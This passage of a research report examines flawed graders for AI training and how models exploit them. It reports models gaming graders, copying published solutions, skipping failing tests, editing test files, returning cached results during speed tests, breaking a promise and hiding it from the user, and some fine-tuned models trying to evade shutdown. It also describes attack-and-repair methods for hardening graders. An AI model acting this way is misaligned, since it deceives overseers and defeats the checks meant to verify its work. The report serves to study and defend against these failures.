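The renaming test catches only shortcuts that depend on names. If all the eastbound trains in a puzzle have both a short car and a red one, a rule about short cars passes both versions, even if the puzzle's author meant the red car. The test carries over to spreadsheets better than to prose, because rerunning a data-cleaning program with the customers renamed would catch typed-in answers, much as SpreadsheetBench's extra workbooks do.

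### When the habit spreads

A model that learns to exploit one grader may also change in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models to imitate more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then exploited flaws in new settings, preferred less knowledgeable graders, and, when writing their own reward functions, chose ones that would give them the highest reward. GPT-4.1 also produced harmful content unrelated to grading, such as fantasies of dictatorship and encouragement to poison a husband, and tried to evade shutdown.

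These models learned by imitating written examples of cheating, not through reinforcement learning on a flawed check. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it needs confirmation with more realistic tasks and training methods. A separate test from December 2025, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, found that the habit generalised more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

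Evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed on whether learning to cheat makes models misaligned more broadly. Anthropic had reported this effect in models that learned to cheat on coding tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models. The models consistently learned to hack, but only some models and runs showed the wider misalignment. Errors that a grader accepts, like the wrong programs in Zhang's study, may be less risky still, because they look like honest attempts and so wouldn't suggest to a model that it is cheating.

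### Following the grader instead of the developer

A model can also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is more general than learning any one shortcut. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It is hard to detect because such a model does what the developer intended whenever the grader rewards that. Asking the model directly is unreliable, since it may recognise the question as a test and give the answer that looks best.

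Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what OpenAI's grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership insists on honesty. In a second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents never describe how an AI model behaves, so neither copy has any behavior to imitate. If the two copies then act differently, the difference shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

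They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
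|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest refusal would fail. It then made the promise, broke it and didn't tell the user. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

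The researchers also used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 kinds of task, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little when two of the other authorities disagreed, which suggests that training had made the models more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

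Learning to exploit a flawed check seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the grader supposedly rewarded it. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

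Repairing a grader might not be enough for a model like the late checkpoint. If someone adds a check for invented claims, the model may stop inventing them only where it predicts the check will run.

The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The method, fine-tuning on fake documents, may also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers had to adjust the documents and training many times before it worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not tell whether the model had none or had failed to absorb the documents. More capable models might also notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

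## How are a grader's weak spots found and repaired?

Developers could have found many of the flaws described so far in a few minutes by deliberately giving the grader bad work. More often, they test it with the reference answer, a solution they know to be correct, and confirm that it gets full marks. This can expose a grader that rejects correct work, but a grader that gives full marks to every file would also pass.

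### Damaging a correct answer

A grader can give the reference answer full marks and still pass a document with a serious error. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 graders for office tasks, and all 603 gave their reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the correct document, an error that would make it useless in practice, and graded it again. None of the 38 graders failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks. The other 13 marked the number wrong, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because the number was one item in a weighted average.

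This corruption test shows whether a grader has a working check for a particular error. The 25 graders needed a new check, while the 13 already had one, but it had too little weight when combined with the other checks.

An even easier test is a do-nothing baseline, in which the tester submits a blank template or the unedited input. This should score close to zero, but a weak grader can give it far more. Many checks test only whether something exists, such as a heading or a file of the right type, and the unedited input often has it already. The baseline also helps testers interpret other scores. If the unedited file gets 0.80, a model that gets 0.85 has earned only a quarter of the marks that required any work.

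Testers can also submit the right numbers as an unlabelled list, or paste the task's instructions into the file. Shi and colleagues report that both tricks can score highly when a grader searches for strings anywhere in the text.

A grader should also be tested with changes that leave the work correct, to check that the score stays the same. One task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, is to schedule a meeting. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that schedules it successfully but with a small difference in timing or format gets zero, the same as an agent that never tried. Such errors are common. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) point out in *Multi-step SWE* that when OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench tasks, the reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

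### Three tests for a spreadsheet grader

Take the table of 12 contracts again. Suppose a function called `grade` compares a cleaned table with the original and returns a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. The variable `source` holds the original table, and `correct` holds a clean version that someone has checked by hand, with the contract IDs as row labels. In Python, the three tests could look like this:

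```python
def test_unedited_input_fails():
    assert grade(source, source) < 0.5

def test_wrong_value_fails():
    wrong = correct.copy()
    wrong.loc["C05", "Value"] = 18000   # should be 1800
    assert grade(source, wrong) < 0.5

def test_new_row_order_passes():
    shuffled = correct.sample(frac=1, random_state=0)
    assert grade(source, shuffled) == 1.0
```

The first test submits the original table as finished work. The second takes the correct table and multiplies one contract's value by ten. The third shuffles the rows, which is harmless unless the task requires a particular order.

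Of the four graders described earlier for this table, only the one that compares cells passes the second test. But if it compares rows by position rather than by ID, it will reject the shuffled table and fail the third test.

Damaging one cell tests only whether the grader checks that cell, so a tester can write a loop that damages each of the 24 dates and values in turn and reports the share of errors the grader catches. Software engineers call this mutation testing. The loop could also delete or repeat each row. collab-eval's duplicated-row probe is a test of this kind. A developer who keeps such probes can rerun them after changing the grader to check that old errors are still caught.

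These tests need a correct answer to start from. When a cell's value is ambiguous, as in row C09, nobody can tell whether changing it damages the table until someone decides which readings to accept.

### From planned errors to real ones

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used similar tests on a grader for AI assistants. The benchmark gives an agent a simulated smartphone with email, messages and a calendar. The grader compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with the actions a person has marked as necessary. Identifiers must match exactly, while a language model compares flexible content such as the text of an email.

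The researchers took correct sequences of actions and made changes that they knew would either keep the run valid or break it. For example, swapping the order of two independent tasks keeps a run valid, but replying to the wrong email makes it fail. They then checked whether the grader's verdict on each altered run matched the expected result.

Such tests are quick, but Froger and colleagues note that the tests catch only the errors that someone expected, and that the altered runs may not resemble anything an agent would do. The researchers therefore labelled 450 runs from real agents by hand. The grader's verdicts matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A simpler grader, in which a language model judged the whole run at once, matched only 72% of the labels, and nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures.

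Froger and colleagues found one flaw only when they used an early version of the grader as a training reward. In search tasks, the grader scores only the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, and the language model accepted it although it contained no meaningful answer. Adding a check on the message's style stopped this.

The 99% figure describes agents that had presumably never trained against the grader. A model in training can produce outputs that no earlier agent would have written, so a hand-labelled sample may miss the ones that matter most.

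### Attack and repair

Developers can look for a grader's weak spots before training by asking a model to cheat. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, built a repair process around this idea. An attacking model tries to get full marks without doing the task. When it succeeds, a repair model analyzes the attack and changes the grader to block it. A third model, the solver, then attempts the task honestly. If the solver fails, the program discards the change and tells the repair model what went wrong. Otherwise the change stays and the attacker tries to fool the new grader. The process ends when the attacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds.

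Suppose the attacker repeats rows in the contracts table, and the repair model then requires every row to match the original exactly. That would block the copies, but the solver would fail too, because cleaning a table changes its cells. The repair model would then have to try a narrower check, such as requiring each identifier to appear exactly once.

Zhong and colleagues' experiment on KernelBench, a set of tasks that ask for faster versions of calculations on graphics chips, shows why the solver matters. To save time, they checked each repair with a fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The final grader blocked every attack in testing, but it also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had disabled a standard tool that most solutions need, and the check missed this because the reference solution doesn't use that tool. The researchers then had the repair model relax the rules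 responsible. The success rate for honest attempts returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the attacks still failed.

The repair process for Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks that agents complete by typing commands, included a solver. The process ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired graders for 77 tasks. Its success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% when it received published exploits. The honest success rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, where the agent had to debug a statistical model, a new check compared the agent's calculation with a reference and rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula in an acceptable way. A single successful solver proves only that at least one honest solution still passes, so a repaired grader can still reject others.

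Some graders cannot be repaired because the visible result they check is the same whether or not the agent did the task. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. In the test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. Similarly, a word count cannot detect that a model read only two pages of a report before summarising it.

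### Stronger attackers and more safeguards

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more elaborate version. Before any attack, a program moves the grader to a separate environment and copies only the agent's output files there, so the agent can't tamper with the grading software. The repair model can change the checks or the list of files to copy. Each repair then has to pass three safeguards. A reviewing model looks for checks that the repair removed or weakened, a program regrades a collection of known honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without hints.

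Zeng and colleagues tested whether a weaker model could prepare graders for stronger models. They ran up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, and then had more capable models attack the resulting graders. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rates, in percent, with three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| What the model knew and tried | Original grader | After separation | After repair |
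|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, with only the task | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheating, with a list of published exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Cheating, with the grader's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| Doing the task honestly | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |

Separation was most effective against the published exploits, which mostly tamper with the software around the grader. After separation, the attacker did better without the list of exploits, which seems to have misled it. But when the attacker could read the code and look for a missing or careless check, separation made little difference, and repairing the checks helped far more.

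The honest success rate counts every honest attempt that the grader accepted, so part of the small drop may come from wrong solutions that the original grader had accepted.

When Opus 5 could see the code, 63.1% of its attempts to cheat still succeeded after all the repairs. These successes all came from 73 of the 102 tasks, where about 88% of attempts worked. On the other 29 tasks, all three attempts failed. A developer could therefore use the attacks to identify the weakest graders and keep them out of training until someone has rewritten them.

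The risk in training probably lies somewhere between the first and third rows of the table. Models in training normally can't read the grader, as in the first row, but they can learn to exploit a flaw from repeated scores alone, as Ray points out about bugs. An attacker with three attempts doesn't get that practice. Zeng and colleagues leave training with repaired graders to future work.

### Does it help to repeat the repairs?

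More rounds made the graders harder to fool, but later rounds helped less. The success rate of the attacker that could read the code fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15.

Later rounds of attack and repair are useful because each repair changes what the attacker can do. In one KernelBench task, the first repairs stopped the attacker from using or altering the stored answers. The attacker then returned correct results during the accuracy check and worthless ones during the speed test. The next repair checked results during the speed test too, but every timed run used the same input, so the attacker calculated the answer once and reused it. The grader now supplies a new input for each run. Collecting attacks only on the original grader might have missed the later ones.

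Zeng and colleagues also tested a one-off repair, in which the repair model received up to 15 successful attacks on the separated grader and fixed them all at once. They ran both methods with and without the safeguards for honest work. The table shows Opus 5's success rates in percent when the attacker could read the grader.

| Method | Cheating | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 96.1 | 94.4 |
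| One-off repair, with safeguards | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| One-off repair, without safeguards | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| Repeated repair, with safeguards | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Repeated repair, without safeguards | 57.5 | 71.2 |

The paper's discussion compares 63.1% for repeated repair with 72.5% for one-off repair, but the 72.5% comes from the variant without safeguards, which rejected many more honest solutions. When both methods keep the safeguards, repeated repair lowers the cheating rate by 20 points, compared with nine for one-off repair, and reduces honest success by less than three points. The recorded model fees were about $1.45 per task for repeated repair and $0.24 for one-off repair.

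Without the safeguards, repeated repair made cheating slightly harder still, but the success rate of honest attempts fell by 20 points. A developer who measured only how well the grader resisted attacks would have chosen the worse grader.

A repaired grader can accept every known honest solution and still reject a new one. In one task, the agent had to build a program that classifies images. The repaired grader accepted all 11 known honest solutions, but it no longer copied a file that a new solver's program needed. The repair model restored the file and kept the new checks.

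The results were similar on the other two collections of tasks. On KernelBench, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks fell to zero without the code but was still 81.1% with it. On SETA, a large set of automatically generated command-line tasks, the success rate with the code was 74.2%.

Some developers already attack graders before using them. Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version of the attack-and-repair process. Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked the graders for their own benchmark of 69 software projects before releasing it in November 2026. In one early version, an attack that returned stored results appeared to make a calculation 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. Experienced engineers also compared every instruction with its grader, which can reveal unfair checks that an attacker has no reason to look for.

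These experiments cover software tasks. A document grader that only reads a finished file is harder to tamper with, so separation would probably help less, and most of the benefit would have to come from better checks. The safeguards may also be weaker for prose. A few honest solutions can represent the correct ways to clean a table fairly well, but good revisions of a report vary so much that a repaired grader could accept every saved example and still reject many other good revisions.

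### Two audits of the same benchmark

Both papers also report how many existing tasks a model can cheat on, but their figures for Terminal Bench 2.0 differ widely. Zhong and colleagues reported exploits for 15% of its tasks in June, while Zeng and colleagues reported 53% in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined, from five benchmarks | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Runs that passed | 4,848 | 4,848 |
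| Passing runs judged to be cheating | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Exploitable tasks in SETA | 238 | 238 |
| Exploitable tasks in the Terminal Bench family | 85 | 171 |
| Exploitable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

Both audits used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 and report exactly the same numbers of runs, so better attackers probably don't explain the change. The researchers apparently assigned the same runs to tasks differently. The Terminal Bench collections overlap and, according to both papers, the counts exclude duplicates, so in June some exploits may have counted only towards another collection. That could explain the low figure for Terminal Bench 2.0, but it doesn't easily explain why the total for the whole family doubled while the number of tasks examined fell. The October account of the audit gives no reason for the change.

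The higher figure may still be too low for newer models, because an audit finds only the exploits its attackers think of. In the repair experiment, Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once on 87% of the original graders without seeing their code. But the experiment's 102 tasks were a different selection, chosen partly because a model could solve them.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

An attacker follows instructions to cheat, so its success rate shows only what is possible. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from ordinary testing at Scale AI, covering five benchmarks and 29 combinations of model and benchmark.

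A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as a command that read the project's version history. A language model then judged whether the run was legitimate, and a second model tried to overturn that judgment. Runs counted as legitimate unless the evidence showed otherwise.

| Verdict | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The agent did the task | – |
| Unearned | The work falls short, but the evidence doesn't establish deliberate exploitation | Tests written in the wrong file, a claim the agent never verified |
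| Violation | The agent knowingly used an improper method that affected the grade or was meant to | Copying a published solution, fitting a result to a leaked part of the answer, skipping a test it knew would fail |

Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The automated verdict matched theirs on all 31. The two researchers disagreed about the other eight, so even people who have the full record sometimes find the boundary between a weak grader and a cheating agent unclear.

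Violations were by far the most common on SWE-Bench Pro V1.0, a collection of software repair tasks, where agents often copied the real project's solution from its version history. In the table, a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it involved one.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
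| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The rise for Anthropic's models may be steeper than the table shows, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had only one, which gave Opus 4.7 more chances to commit a violation. The table also makes OpenAI's oldest model, GPT-5.1 Codex, look better than it was, because it omits the model's unearned passes on 29 tasks, where the evidence did not meet the standard for a violation.

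The later fall is harder to interpret because the table covers only tasks that a model passed. If a model stops copying a solution and then fails, that task drops out of its results. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues therefore looked only at the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 66.7%, compared with 11.1% for Fable 5.1. The choice of tasks thus explains only about seven points of the fall.

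It explains even less of the change at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on 71 of the 104 tasks. GPT-6 Astra failed only eight of the 104, so it must have passed at least 63 of those 71, without a confirmed violation on any of them.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless do not attribute the difference between the old and new models to better alignment, because they used existing runs in which not every model had the same access to version history and the internet. A model that couldn't reach the published solution couldn't copy it. Running the old and new models in identical environments would settle the question.

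The drop is also much less clear outside this benchmark. On the other four, no model had violations on more than 13% of the compared tasks. On Terminal Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 had two violations among 67 tasks and Fable 5 had one. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional computer tasks, both had two among 21. Cheating rates have long depended heavily on the test. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one research benchmark, RE-Bench, and 0.7% on another, HCAST. The difference may be partly because RE-Bench let the model see how the scoring worked.

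### Closing one route and leaving another

Luo and colleagues then repaired three tasks and tested whether the repairs worked. In one, an agent had used the version history to open a protected file. A patch removed the file from the history, and the agent's commands failed when the researchers reran them, which by the usual standard meant the repair was complete.

The researchers then let agents attempt the task from scratch, and in one of seven attempts an agent read the same protected content from another copy in the environment. After the researchers removed that copy too, agents made four new attempts. One passed legitimately, and none reached the protected content. Repeating an old attack tests whether one route is closed, but not whether an agent will find another.

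In a task about building a computer model of an industrial robot, three AI models had downloaded a finished description from three different websites. The researchers cut off internet access altogether, because blocking only those three addresses would have left any other copies available. Fable 5 then solved the task in one of three attempts, and the other models failed every time. The one pass showed that the task was still possible. If every attempt had failed, the researchers could not have told whether the test was fair but difficult or broken.

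A document task could have the same problem. Suppose a model has been copying expected values from a reference spreadsheet. Deleting the spreadsheet won't help if the same values appear in an example report. The developer needs to let a model try again and then inspect how it got its answer.

All of this evidence comes from three tasks and a small number of new attempts. No agent reached protected information after the final patches, but one might with a different model or more attempts.

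### Do the newest models cheat less?

On 6 December 2026, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The evaluation behind the story appears to be the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives these results:

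| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

"Less likely" here means less likely than other companies' models. The figures do not compare GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's models from a year earlier, so they can't show whether cheating has declined over time. Luo and colleagues' audit is better evidence on that question, despite the differences between its test environments.

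Gray Swan also defines reward hacking broadly. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The test counts tampering with a scorer as well as reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A model's reward-hacking rate on this test therefore doesn't show how often it would exploit a grader that counts rows or searches for citation markers.

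Developers still have reason to look for cheating when one test shows a low rate. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Every model that AISI tested for this behavior tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it. Developers therefore need to inspect the record of what a model did, not just ask it whether it cheated.

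## How should several checks be combined into one score?

A grader can detect a fatal error and still give the output a high score, as 13 of the 38 graders in Scale AI's corruption test did. How much an error lowers the score depends on the formula that combines the checks.

### Three tables under four formulas

Suppose each check *k* gives a score *s<sub>k</sub>* between 0 and 1 and has a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, with the weights adding up to 1. The grader can take the weighted average *A*, the minimum *M*, the product *P*, or an average with a hard cap, *H*:

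$$A = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad M = \min_k s_k, \qquad P = \prod_k s_k$$

$$H = \begin{cases} \min(A, c) & \text{if a critical check fails} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In collab-eval, row preservation has a weight of 0.35. For the table of 12 contracts, we can give correct units a weight of 0.35 as well, and format a weight of 0.30. We can set the cap *c* to 0.20, the value collab-eval uses for briefs without citations, and apply it when row preservation scores below 0.5.

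| Output | Rows | Units | Format | Average | Minimum | Product | Average with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: all 12 contracts, correctly converted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slightly flawed: all 12, with a few wrong units and dates | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Polished with a fatal error: 3 of the 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

All four formulas rank these outputs in the same order. Their rankings differ for a table that keeps all 12 contracts but converts them badly, scoring 0.2 for units and 0.6 for format. Its plain average is 0.60, which ranks it below the table that lost nine contracts, while the other three formulas rank it above that table.

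That matters in training, where GRPO compares each attempt with its group. If a group contains the rough table and three of the polished, incomplete ones, averaging the checks gives the rough table an advantage of −1.73 and each incomplete table +0.58, which trains the model to drop rows. With the cap, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. But if the group contains one perfect table and three incomplete ones, the cap makes no difference. The perfect table gets +1.73 whether the others all score 0.65, 0.20 or 0, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

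The minimum and the product also penalize fatal errors, but they handle ordinary flaws worse. The minimum ignores every check except the lowest, so a model that scores 0.5 on units gains nothing by improving its format score from 0.7 to 1. The product compounds small flaws, so ten checks at 0.9 each give 0.35, although their average and minimum are both 0.9.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes two advantages of averaging. Several criteria with different weights can produce many reward levels instead of two, and independent errors in the criteria partly cancel out. Five yes-or-no checks can give up to 32 different totals, so two imperfect attempts can often get different scores.

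A check's influence on the combined score depends on its gain as well as its weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between its average score for outputs that satisfy it and for those that don't, and its effective influence as weight times gain. Suppose a judge scores clear texts 0.9 for clarity and unclear ones 0.1, but scores faithful texts 0.6 for faithfulness and unfaithful ones 0.5. With equal weights, clarity has eight times the influence of faithfulness.

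When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the rankings got worse. With one judge model, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion could separate two outputs.

### Lost rows and missing citations

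collab-eval has no cap for lost rows. A table that lost nine of its 12 rows can score 0.65 if everything else is perfect, while a brief without citations can score at most 0.20. Yet iris-axon-lab describes the lost rows as the "most insidious failure mode" in the harness.

A grader could cap the score for missing rows only when the loss passes a threshold, just as the citation cap applies only when the marker score falls below 0.5. Without a threshold, one might defend treating the two differently because row loss comes in degrees. A table missing one row of 500 hardly deserves 0.20, whereas a brief without any citation markers clearly fails.

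Lost rows are also more harmful to the reader, because they can go unnoticed, while anyone can see that a brief has no citations. The difference in scores therefore seems unjustified, and if either failure deserves the lower cap, it is the lost rows.

However, a cap is only as reliable as the check that triggers it. Output with repeated rows would avoid a cap based on the row count, just as a brief with inaccurate citations can avoid the cap of 0.20.

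In GRPO, the difference between 0.65 and 0.20 has no direct effect, because spreadsheets and briefs are in separate groups. But it matters when someone averages the scores across tasks, because a model that loses rows then looks better than one that forgets citations.

### What does a score of 0.5 teach?

In a weighted average, the 0.5 that collab-eval gives to unassessed faithfulness adds the same amount to every attempt. If faithfulness has weight *w* and the other checks contribute *q<sub>i</sub>* to attempt *i*, the reward and its distance from the group average are

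$$r_i = q_i + 0.5w, \qquad r_i - m = q_i - \bar{q}$$

Here *m* is the average reward and *q̄* is the average of the other checks' contributions. The constant cancels and doesn't change the standard deviation. Suppose *w* is 0.3, and a faithful revision and one with an invented claim both earn 0.70 from the other checks. The constant raises both scores to 0.85, so training doesn't favor the faithful one. If inventing a subject turns a passive sentence into an active one, training will favor the invention.

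Scoring every attempt 0, or every attempt 1, would have the same effect, so leaving the score at 0.5 is no safer in this kind of training than treating it as a pass. A score of 0.5 also doesn't guarantee a low total. iris-axon-lab gives a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the revision with the invented claim, which extends above the 0.88 its hypothetical naive grader awards.

Changing the formula doesn't help when one check gives every output 0.5. In a product, that check halves every reward, but dividing the rewards by their standard deviation cancels the halving. With the minimum, no output can score above 0.5, so the grader can no longer distinguish good work from mediocre work.

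The constant no longer cancels out when a judge scores only some of the attempts. An unfaithful revision might get 0.2 from the judge but 0.5 if the judge can't read it, which rewards unreadable output. Real judges can be even more lenient. Shi and colleagues describe one that received the text of a financial memo without its charts and marked the chart items correct, even though it wrote that it couldn't verify them. After the researchers added a model that could read the charts, the judge detected a bar drawn with the wrong sign.

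A developer has three alternatives to the constant:

| Treatment | Effect in training | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the reward until someone assesses the output | Unassessed work teaches the model nothing | If nobody assesses it, the model can't learn about length or voice either |
| Send the output to a judge | A faithful revision can earn more than an unfaithful one | Each judgment costs money and may be wrong |
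| Cap the total, for example at 0.6 | Outputs above the cap tie, so the model stops gaining from further polish | Below the cap, an invented claim still costs nothing |

Only the judge's score can discourage the model from inventing claims. A cap is more useful in a published score, where it keeps an unassessed revision from looking excellent. To save money, the grader can run the cheap checks first and send only the outputs that pass to the judge. Outputs that fail get zero, so none earns credit for a quality that nobody measured.

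### Partial credit for a program that runs

Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *SheetAlign*, give partial credit deliberately. They trained a spreadsheet agent with 4 billion parameters that writes Python programs to edit workbooks. The first stage of training used this reward:

| Part of the reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Correct results | Up to 0.82 |
| The program runs | 0.10 |
| Output quality | 0.06 |
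| The program fails to run | A penalty of 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the error |

Wang and colleagues give a program that runs but produces wrong results a "small positive reward". They don't state its exact size, and the terms apply differently depending on the outcome. If the last two positive terms were added together, the reward would be 0.16, compared with 0.98 for a fully correct program.

Under GRPO, even a small reward can produce a large advantage. If one program in a group of four runs but gives wrong results, and the other three crash with the same penalty, the wrong program gets an advantage of +1.73, exactly what a correct one would get in its place. This teaches a weak model to write code that runs, but a program that changes nothing also runs. Once the model starts to solve the task, a group might have rewards of 0.98 for a correct program, 0.16 for a wrong one that runs, and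 −0.12 for each of two that crash. The advantages are then about +1.68, −0.14, −0.77 and −0.77, so training slightly discourages the wrong program.

The risk was probably small here because 97.1% of programs on SpreadsheetBench already ran before training. The benefit on that benchmark was also small. Average accuracy was 29.1% when only the outcome was rewarded and 29.3% with the combined reward, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 29.7%. On a second benchmark, which uses business spreadsheets, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 24.0%.

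In the next stage, Wang and colleagues replaced the correctness term with a measure of progress:

$$R_{\text{progress}} = 0.75\,F_1 + 0.25\,H$$

*F*<sub>1</sub> combines precision and recall over the edited cells, as in TabClean, and *H* here is 1 only if the whole task is correct. If a task requires 20 edits and the program makes 19 correctly and one wrongly, *F*<sub>1</sub> is 0.95 and the progress score is 0.71. Most of the 0.29 loss comes from missing the bonus for a complete solution. But an error in the most important total lowers the score by the same amount as an error in a minor cell. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on SpreadsheetBench and 1.3 on the other benchmark, though this stage also involved further training on selected tasks, so the new reward may not be the only cause.

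### The cost of strictness

The opposite approach is to score a perfect result 1 and everything else 0. Shi and colleagues describe an OSWorld 2.0 task in which an agent has to read emails, find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The grader makes one comparison with a reference file. On the public leaderboard, a leading model scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

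That reversal doesn't prove that the grader was wrong, because a strong model can make a mistake that a weaker one avoids. If the strong model passes 60% of the time and the weak one 40%, only the weak model will pass in 16% of single comparisons. But a score of zero doesn't show whether the strong model missed one item or did nothing.

The task isn't typical of the benchmark either. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the benchmark's paper, reports an average of 27.25 partial-credit checkpoints per task. The best model completed only 20.6% of the tasks but scored 54.8% with partial credit, so pass-or-fail scoring would discard much of the information about its work.

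In training, strictness can leave a model with nothing to learn from. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains no pass is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model satisfies each of ten independent requirements 70% of the time. It meets all ten in only 2.8% of attempts, so about 63% of groups of 16 attempts contain no pass, and every advantage in those groups is zero.

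Strict checks also reject acceptable work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them, the agent had done the task acceptably, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. The graders had wrongly rejected five of the 23 runs on WebArena, a set of website tasks, but none of the 24 on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. Requiring an output to pass many checks compounds such errors. If each of ten independent checks wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, together they reject about 18%.

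### Gates for core facts, grades for the rest

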